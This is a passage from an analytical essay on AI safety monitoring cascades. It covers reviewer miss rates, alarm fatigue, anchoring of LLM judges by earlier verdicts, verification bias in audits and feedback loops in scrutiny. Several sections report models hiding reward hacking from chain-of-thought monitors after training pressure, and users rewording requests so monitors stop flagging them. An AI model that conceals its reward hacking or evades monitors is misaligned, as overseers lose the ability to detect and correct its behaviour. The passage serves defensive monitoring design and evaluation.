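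The running example's queue is close to both of Wolfe's conditions, at different stages. About 0.9% of the exchanges that the first monitor flags are harmful. If the monitors' errors are independent, the share rises to about 45% among exchanges that both monitors flag. The table applies Wolfe's miss rates to a human reviewer at the end of the pipeline.

| What the reviewer reads | Exchanges in the queue | Harmful ones in the queue | Harmful ones the reviewer finds |
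|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the first monitor flags | 10,089 | 90 | 63 |
| Only what both monitors flag | 181 | 81 | 75 |

The second monitor misses nine harmful exchanges, but the pipeline catches 12 more overall because the reviewer misses fewer. The product rule for serial testing would not predict this gain because it treats each check's sensitivity as fixed. The size of the gain is uncertain because reading conversations may differ from searching images. The gain would also shrink if the monitors shared false alarms. If the second monitor repeated a fifth of the first one's false alarms, only 4% of the queue would be harmful.

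Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the misses as a shift in the searcher's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need to report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to lapses of attention. An operator could offset a stricter criterion by telling reviewers to report weaker suspicions, but that would not help a reviewer whose attention had lapsed.

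Most remedies have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one worked, which was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cancers among the images did not improve sensitivity over having each image screened twice. For an AI company, these results suggest removing false flags before they reach people rather than trying to keep people alert while they review them.

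### Alarms that nobody investigates

Frequent alarms may lead hospital staff to stop checking, whereas people who miss a rare target have still looked for it. Devices in adult intensive care produce around 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% require no action, according to figures in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. The resulting loss of sensitivity, called *alarm fatigue*, leads to late, inadequate or absent responses.

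*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that when an alarm sounded, intensive-care nurses silenced it, ignored it, responded late or switched it off without finding the cause 61% of the time. After the hospital introduced a manual on handling alarms, the figure was still 53%. Workload may explain part of this, but *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites evidence that fatigue grows as the share of false alarms rises from 30% to 70%.

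More than 99% of the flags in the first monitor's queue are false, which is well beyond that range. Alarm fatigue predicts that reviewers will leave flags unopened or close them after a glance, while the research on rare targets predicts that they will read a harmful exchange and clear it. Anchoring predicts the opposite error, agreeing with a false flag. A new reviewer who sees a confident verdict is probably more prone to anchoring, while one who has just cleared 300 false flags is probably more prone to dismissing a real one. Such dismissal fits the approval study described earlier, in which Claude Code testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as the session went on.

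A company can find out which error its reviewers make by planting some exchanges it knows are harmful and some it knows are harmless, then counting the mistakes on each kind. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because a reviewer who dismisses everything in this queue is right 99% of the time.

### How earlier verdicts move language models

An earlier verdict can shift a language model's judgement even when it holds no information. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a score for an earlier attempt, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models scored the texts lower than they did without it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell the most, by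 0.7 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

The second experiment is closer to a monitoring cascade. A small model sorted marketing messages by whether they complied with a set of rules, and GPT-4.1 then rechecked the messages. People had already labelled the same messages correctly.

| Messages | Measure | Without a label | With a wrong earlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 that the small model got wrong | Errors GPT-4.1 corrected | 21.6% | 11.3% |
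| 219 that the small model got right | GPT-4.1's accuracy | 76.3% | 68.5% |

The small model's mistake roughly halved the chance that the larger model would correct it. In the second group, where the researchers assigned the wrong labels themselves, GPT-4.1 changed 17 of its 167 correct answers to the label it saw. This is the 10% rate in the anchoring example above.

An earlier verdict can sway a checker even when the checker can gather its own evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, had four models judge whether AI agents had succeeded at their work, using tools to inspect it. They gave the judge a false note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. When every note gave the wrong verdict, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 76% to 47%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 75% to 67%. In one case the judge confirmed that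 an agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database, then failed the agent in deference to the expert.

That case is typical of the two Claude models. In 67–75% of their harmful reversals, they investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. They also gave way more often when they investigated for longer, so telling them to investigate more would probably not help.

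The wording of the note matters. In a related test, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a list of possible faults in an agent's work and counted how many more it reported after reading a note. The figures are shares of the faults it had not reported before reading the note.

| Note | Share of the remaining faults that the judge added |
|---|---|
| A domain expert tagged the work as having these faults | 80% |
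| An automated checker tagged it | 54% |
| An earlier language-model judge tagged it | 38% |
| An automated checker tagged it as "possibly" having them | 22% |
| An expert's review flagged these faults, which the judge should verify | 22% |

A monitor's flag therefore anchors the next checker less than an expert's opinion does, but it can still do considerable harm. A flag is a claim of failure, and on four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure also overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success.

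Experiments on this question have had mixed results. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models audit code with notes from an analysis program, some of which had been falsified. False alarms did no measurable harm. When a note wrongly claimed that repaired code lacked a safety check, one DeepSeek model looked for the check and found it, and it judged 79% of the functions correctly, compared with 67% when the notes were true. False reassurance was more dangerous. When a note claimed that a missing check was present, the model's accuracy on vulnerable code fell from 75% to 64%. On average, false reassurance also harmed seven other models more than false alarms did.

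The two experiments may conflict because their notes contained different information. An alarm in the code experiment named a check that the model could look up, while the expert's note in the agent experiment gave only a verdict. If that is the reason, a flag that points to something checkable harms the next checker's judgement less than an accusation without details. The result also suggests caution about telling a checker that an earlier monitor passed something, since the models were less likely to dispute favourable verdicts.

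*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models judged code after being told, without explanation, that an automated analysis had marked it safe or vulnerable. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the "vulnerable" label raised detection of real flaws by 28 percentage points and false alarms by 32. Precision hardly changed for any model, so the label changed how readily the models flagged code without making them better at telling good code from bad. GPT-5.2 flagged less after a "vulnerable" label.

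After a flag, an operator can make the next checker more likely to raise one too by lowering its threshold, without telling it about the first flag. The operator then knows the size and direction of the change. Telling the checker about that flag also shifts its threshold, but by an amount that varies with the model and the wording.

### Can instructions or explanations fix it?

Telling a model to ignore the earlier verdict does not work reliably. A warning removed the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages, but in the one scoring task where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it, the scores fell as much as without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made them fall further. In the agent experiment, a one-line warning cut the share of correct verdicts that Sonnet 4.6 abandoned from 18% to 5%. But it also cut the share of mistakes that a note led the model to correct, from 30% to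 12%.

Liu and Gao found that their best instruction failed when they repeated the test on new code. It worked better to check each claim in a separate call and then show the auditor which claims had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false reassurance by 12 percentage points. A second model gained about half as much, and its gain could have been due to chance.

The operator cannot rely on the checker's explanations to show whether an earlier warning influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that models' written reasons seldom mention the cue that influenced them, and that the models which did mention it still shifted their verdicts. The operator also cannot rely on a more capable model to resist such cues. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models were still influenced by authority and majority opinion, and in which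 debate between judges amplified some biases.

### The missing test on safety monitors

These experiments used essays, marketing messages, computer code and agents' ordinary work. No published study seems to have given a safety monitor a real flag from an earlier monitor and measured how the flag affected its verdict.

A company could test how a warning from its first monitor affects its second by using exchanges it already knows to be harmful or harmless, including some that the first monitor flagged and some that it passed. The second monitor would score four versions of each exchange in separate calls: with no note, with a note that the first monitor flagged it, with the relevant passages but no verdict, and with an irrelevant note of the same length. The note about the flag would be false for some exchanges, so that the company could separate the effect of the note from that of the text.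 The company would need about 2,300 harmless exchanges per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 2%, or fewer if it used the same exchanges for every version.

To decide whether to tell a monitor about an earlier flag, the operator should compare two scores. One comes from a monitor that knows about a true flag, and the other comes from a monitor that doesn't, which the operator then combines with the same flag. Both scores use the same information, so if the informed monitor is better at separating harmful from harmless exchanges, it is using the flag in a way that the operator's formula cannot, and the operator should disclose the flag to it. If the informed monitor only flags more exchanges, harmful and harmless alike, a lower threshold would have the same effect.

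Researchers could run a version of this test now with the benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). The benchmark gives a model one alert from a security detector and lets it search a company's records before deciding whether the threat is real. Researchers could vary how confidently the alert is worded while keeping the records the same.

### What to tell the second checker

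Until someone runs that experiment, the operator has to choose on indirect evidence.

| What the second checker receives | How the flag enters the decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | The operator combines the scores afterwards | The checker may miss harm that depends on context |
| The exchange and the earlier verdict | Through the checker's own judgement | Nobody can tell how far the verdict moved the score |
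| The exchange and the relevant context, without a verdict | The operator combines the scores afterwards | The choice of context can hint at the verdict |

The blind design is the best default for a single output. Anthropic's cascade uses it and combines the two scores with fixed weights. Blindness prevents anchoring, but it does not stop two monitors from making the same mistakes, and on its own it may not improve the second judgement much. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared models that looked for errors in a fresh session with models that did so in the session where they had produced the work. On F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, the fresh sessions scored 28.6% and the others 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

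The second checker's judgement also depends on what it is asked to do. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) found that a second round of review raised the number of real errors found per item from 2.6 to 3.0, and the number of false ones from 5.2 to 8.5. It attributes the false errors to reviewers inventing problems when under pressure to report something new. An operator should therefore ask the second checker to score the exchange afresh rather than to find what the first one saw.

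The main objection to blind review is that some harm can be detected only in context. A request to send an email looks harmless until the checker knows that the agent wrote the email to steal passwords. A blind checker that reads only the last message would clear the request, and the operator would wrongly treat that as evidence of innocence.

The next checker needs the earlier messages but not the earlier verdict. *Extract-and-evaluate* monitors, in which one model picks out passages from an agent's run and another scores them, come close to this design. In *Back to Basics* (2026), the instructions tell the second model to treat the passages as "selected evidence rather than proof of wrongdoing", but they also say that another monitor found these parts particularly suspicious, which reveals much of the verdict. A more neutral version would describe the passages only as relevant and include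 some that suggest the agent is innocent.

The conversation history can mislead a monitor even without an earlier warning. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, monitors that read the whole conversation and judged the purpose of its tasks nearly always gave an agent's refusal to do harm a suspicion score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10.

Sharing context also brings back double counting. If the same earlier message raised both monitors' scores, adding the scores counts that message twice, even though the second monitor never saw the first one's verdict. The operator can avoid this by measuring the second monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate on exchanges that the first monitor flagged, with the same context it will see in use. The resulting likelihood ratio already accounts for the overlap.

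A human reviewer may infer the earlier monitor's verdict from the queue, since only flagged conversations arrive there. Adding some conversations that no monitor flagged, with the same amount of history attached, makes that inference less certain. Their share has to stay small, because each harmless conversation added makes harm rarer in the queue and so easier to miss.

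## When extra scrutiny distorts its own evidence

A company can calculate a monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate only on cases whose true status it knows. In real traffic, it usually learns that status by investigating, and it investigates mostly what its monitors flag. Escalation therefore determines much of the evidence the company later uses to judge its monitors and train new ones.

### Misses that nobody counts

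Suppose the company in the running example investigates only the 10,089 exchanges that the first monitor flags. It finds 90 harmful exchanges, all of them flagged, so its records show a sensitivity of 100%. The records omit the 10 harmful exchanges that the monitor missed, and they would still show 100% if the monitor had missed half of all harmful exchanges.

Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Reid, Lachs and Feinstein that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

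*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) includes an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. A biopsy shows who really has it, but not everyone gets one.

| Scan result | People | Biopsies | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal for 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%. Both figures are misleading because three quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, but only a tenth of those with normal scans did.

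Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It assumes that the checked cases in each row are typical of the whole row, and scales them up:

estimated harm caught = number flagged × share harmful among the flagged cases checked

estimated harm missed = number not flagged × share harmful among the unflagged cases checked

corrected sensitivity = harm caught / (harm caught + harm missed)

In the example, the scan caught about 67 cancers (100 × 50/75) and missed about 50 (400 × 5/40). The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67/117, or 57%, and the same method gives a specificity of 91%. The scan is poor at finding cancer and good at clearing healthy people, the opposite of how it seemed before the correction.

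The correction works only if, among cases with the same test result, harmful and harmless cases are equally likely to get a thorough check. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a prostate cancer study in which 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one of them had a biopsy, because software had spotted a lesion on his scan, so he was not typical of the other 220. The paper cites a recommendation to give the definitive test to a random share of people who screen negative.

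Escalation can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the company also checks all 10,000 unflagged exchanges from accounts it is watching closely, and finds 5 of the 10 misses there. If it applied that rate to all unflagged traffic, it would estimate about 495 misses and a sensitivity of 15%, rather than the true 90%. It should apply the correction separately to watched accounts and to all other accounts, as Day and colleagues do for each combination of test results. To do that, the company needs a record of why it checked each exchange.

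### How large a random sample has to be

Even with random checks, the correction is unstable when the checks find few misses. In the cancer example, Cronin and Vickers show that finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also re-examine a 2004 paper by Dannecker and colleagues that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for an HPV test. Finding one missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

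The problem is worse in AI monitoring because harm is so rare. If the company checks a random 10,000 of the 989,911 unflagged exchanges, no possible result comes close to the true sensitivity of 90%. The company has about a 90% chance of finding no misses, which gives a corrected sensitivity of 100%. If it finds one, the formula scales that up to 99 misses, which gives 48%, and finding more lowers the estimate further.

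Let m be the share of unflagged exchanges that are harmful, and n the number of random checks. Then

chance of finding at least one miss = 1 − (1 − m)^n

For a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, n has to be about 3/m. In the running example, m is about 1 in 99,000, so the company would need about 297,000 checks. It would need about 990,000 to find ten misses on average.

A sample with no misses also limits how many misses there can be overall. The table assumes that the company already knows the monitor catches 90 harmful exchanges per million and that it wants 95% confidence.

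| Sensitivity the company wants to demonstrate | Random checks needed, with no misses found | Chance of finding none if the true sensitivity is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 33,000 | 72% |
| At least 75% | 99,000 | 37% |
| At least 90% | 297,000 | 5% |

A reviewer who spent one minute on each exchange would need 550 hours for 33,000 checks and almost 5,000 hours for 297,000. If harm were ten times as common, a tenth as many checks would be enough.

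Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly judged 1 in 1,000 harmless exchanges to be harmful, an audit of 297,000 exchanges would produce about 297 false discoveries and 3 real ones, so each apparent miss needs a second review. A language model could do the first review far more cheaply, but the audit would overlook any harm that both this model and the first monitor miss.

The company can find more misses by checking more heavily where they are likely. Suppose the 20,000 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores contain 7 of the 10 misses. The company checks all of these and a random 1 in 100 of the remaining 970,000 or so. With about 29,700 checks, it finds at least 7 misses, while a uniform sample of that size would find 0.3 on average.

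To estimate the total number of misses, the company weights each miss it finds by one divided by the chance that it would check that exchange. A miss among the high scores counts once, and a miss among the low scores counts 100 times. The estimate is right on average but imprecise. A single miss among the low scores would lower the estimated sensitivity to about 46%, and even if the company found none there, there could still be as many as about 300. Targeted sampling is therefore useful for collecting examples of missed harm, but it gives only weak evidence that little of it remains.

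### Patrols that follow their own records

A biased estimate can get worse if it is also used to decide where to look next. Researchers have studied this most closely in *predictive policing*, where software uses past crime records to recommend where police should patrol.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examined what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used a program called PredPol to look for drug crime. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that the program would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. In a second experiment, the researchers assumed that patrols would increase recorded crime by 20% in the places the program chose, and fed the increase back into the program. The program's confidence in its predictions then rose sharply,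 according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explain the loop with a simple model. One officer covers two areas, and an urn contains red balls for the first area and black balls for the second. Each morning, someone draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn, so the balls are a record of discovered crime.

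When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck, so it can't be used to tell that the rates are equal. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

When the rates differ even slightly, the record runs away. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the share of patrols that go to the second area eventually approaches 100%. The chance of adding a ball for an area on any day is

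share of balls for that area × crime rate in that area

The record therefore counts the number of visits as well as the amount of crime, and each crime found makes further visits more likely.

The system can correct this by discarding some records. If the officer goes to the first area 90% of the time, the system should drop 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the second area. The chance of adding a ball for either area is then its crime rate multiplied by both areas' shares of the balls. The product of those shares is the same for both areas, so the balls accumulate in proportion to the true crime rates. Dividing each record by the chance of a visit, the same weighting as in the audit above, has the same effect without discarding anything.

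Ensign and colleagues tested this in simulations based on the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime. The area with more recorded crime should have received 56.7% of patrols. The uncorrected urn model assigned it 100%, while the corrected model settled near 56.7%. PredPol did not always reach an extreme allocation, but its results varied widely between simulations. With the correction, they varied around the right share.

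Crime reports from residents also help, because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, which is only slightly too many. This assumes that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is noisy and skewed, and that their correction might not work without this assumption.

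### Which users the loop can affect

Human review of AI conversations can produce the same loop, because reviewers' time is limited like the officer's. Suppose 2% of conversations break the rules in each of two customer groups, but the record so far shows 30 violations for the first group and 10 for the second. Reviewers read 1,000 conversations a month and divide their time in proportion to that record. They read 750 conversations from the first group and find 15 violations, then read 250 from the second and find 5. The record is now 45 to 15, still three to one, which seems to confirm that the first group is worse. Dividing the month's violations by the conversations read would show a rate of 2% in both.

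Automated monitoring differs from policing because the first monitor reads everything. If a company ranks users by the rate at which that monitor flags them at its normal threshold, closer scrutiny of one user cannot raise that user's rank. If the company also counts flags from extra checks or a lowered threshold, scrutiny can raise a user's rank and so lead to more scrutiny. This feedback loop can be worse than the one in the urn model of policing, where the officer records only real crimes, because a harmless user can keep collecting false flags.

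A feedback loop around an account can last for years, but one within a single agent run ends with the run unless the flags enter the account's history or a training set. Unlike a neighbourhood under extra policing, an offender can open a new account, so even an accurate record of the old one may not show where the offender is now.

A ban stops evidence completely. Ensign and colleagues point out that hiring algorithms get feedback only on the people who were hired. Similarly, a company that bans a harmless user will never see the ordinary use that would have revealed its mistake. No weighting can correct for this, because the company has no chance of observing that user on the same account again.

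Concentrating checks on one group can be reasonable. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, but an officer who wanted to find as many crimes as possible would always go to the area with the higher crime rate, 11%. An AI company may also prefer to check where it expects to prevent the most harm. But it would be a mistake to treat the resulting record as evidence that one group misbehaves far more than another, or to stop checking the other group and miss any change in its behavior.

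### When acting on a signal wears it out

Retraining can make a monitor's blind spots permanent. Suppose the company trains its next monitor on the harmful exchanges it has confirmed and treats all unflagged traffic as harmless. If the 10 missed exchanges all used the same trick, every example of that trick in the training data would be labeled "harmless".

Using a signal in training can also change the behaviour that produces it. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of misconduct. One sign is a plan for *reward hacking*, getting a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

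Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A company that watched only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. A monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of hacks at the start of training and 64% at the end.

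In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in the other run. This was one small run that did not contribute to any production model, and the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

Hiding the reasoning from the penalty may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that in simple test environments, penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final answer also removed the admission from its reasoning. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.)

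Filtering the training data could have a similar effect, even without a penalty. Suppose a company collects 1,000 agent runs that contain shortcuts, and the agent doesn't mention the shortcut in 112 of them. The company discards the runs that a monitor flags and trains a model on the rest. If the monitor catches 90% of the mentioned shortcuts and none of the others, about 201 runs remain for training, and 56% of those conceal the shortcut.

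Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic and warns that later models could partly inherit obscured reasoning if they learn from the affected ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

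Blocking a reply can teach the user how to evade the monitor, even though it does not retrain the model. Suppose the first monitor catches 90 harmful exchanges, and after some refusals the attackers behind 60 of them learn to reword their requests to avoid being flagged. Harmless users don't know what triggered the monitor, so they keep triggering it as often as before. The monitor's sensitivity falls to 30%, and the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 90 to 30. An operator who still used the old ratio would overestimate the odds that a flagged user is an attacker by a factor of three.

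### Keeping some evidence separate

Google could see what had happened because it examined the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. A company can plan for this kind of check by reserving at least one monitoring signal that it never uses for training or blocking. The drawback is that the reserved signal, even if it is a good one, doesn't prevent any harm directly. The company also has to resist using it for training or blocking when the other monitors start to fail, because that is when an independent measure is most valuable.

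The misses that a random audit finds are the most useful examples for training the next monitor, but if the company trains on all of them, it can't use them to test whether the new monitor detects that kind of harm in general. One compromise is to train on misses from earlier months and test on those from later ones, which also shows whether the monitor still works as attacks change.

Testing a monitor with planted attacks can take 100 exchanges instead of hundreds of thousands. If the monitor catches 90 of 100, its sensitivity to attacks of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. But the test covers only attacks that the company has thought of. Random audits can reveal others, and the company can use the same audit sample to estimate how often two monitors make the same mistakes.

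The main drawback of random audits, besides the time they take reviewers, is the loss of privacy. In the running example, a company that checked 297,000 unflagged exchanges would read private messages from many people it had no reason to suspect, and find about three harmful exchanges. Removing names before review would reduce the intrusion, though messages often reveal who wrote them.

A company can also test escalation by leaving a random tenth of flagged accounts at the normal threshold, then auditing equal samples of these and the escalated accounts in the same way. The comparison would show how much harm the lower threshold prevents and how many extra false alarms it causes. Some harm from the accounts left at the normal threshold would go unstopped, so this test makes sense for mild suspicion but not for suspected weapons work.

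All of these methods depend on good records. For each check, the company should store what prompted it, which threshold applied, and the chance that the exchange would be selected. The company has to set that chance before the check because it can't reliably reconstruct it afterwards. When a reviewer opens a conversation on a hunch, the chance is unknown, so the company should leave the case out of its estimates, though it can still act on what the reviewer finds.
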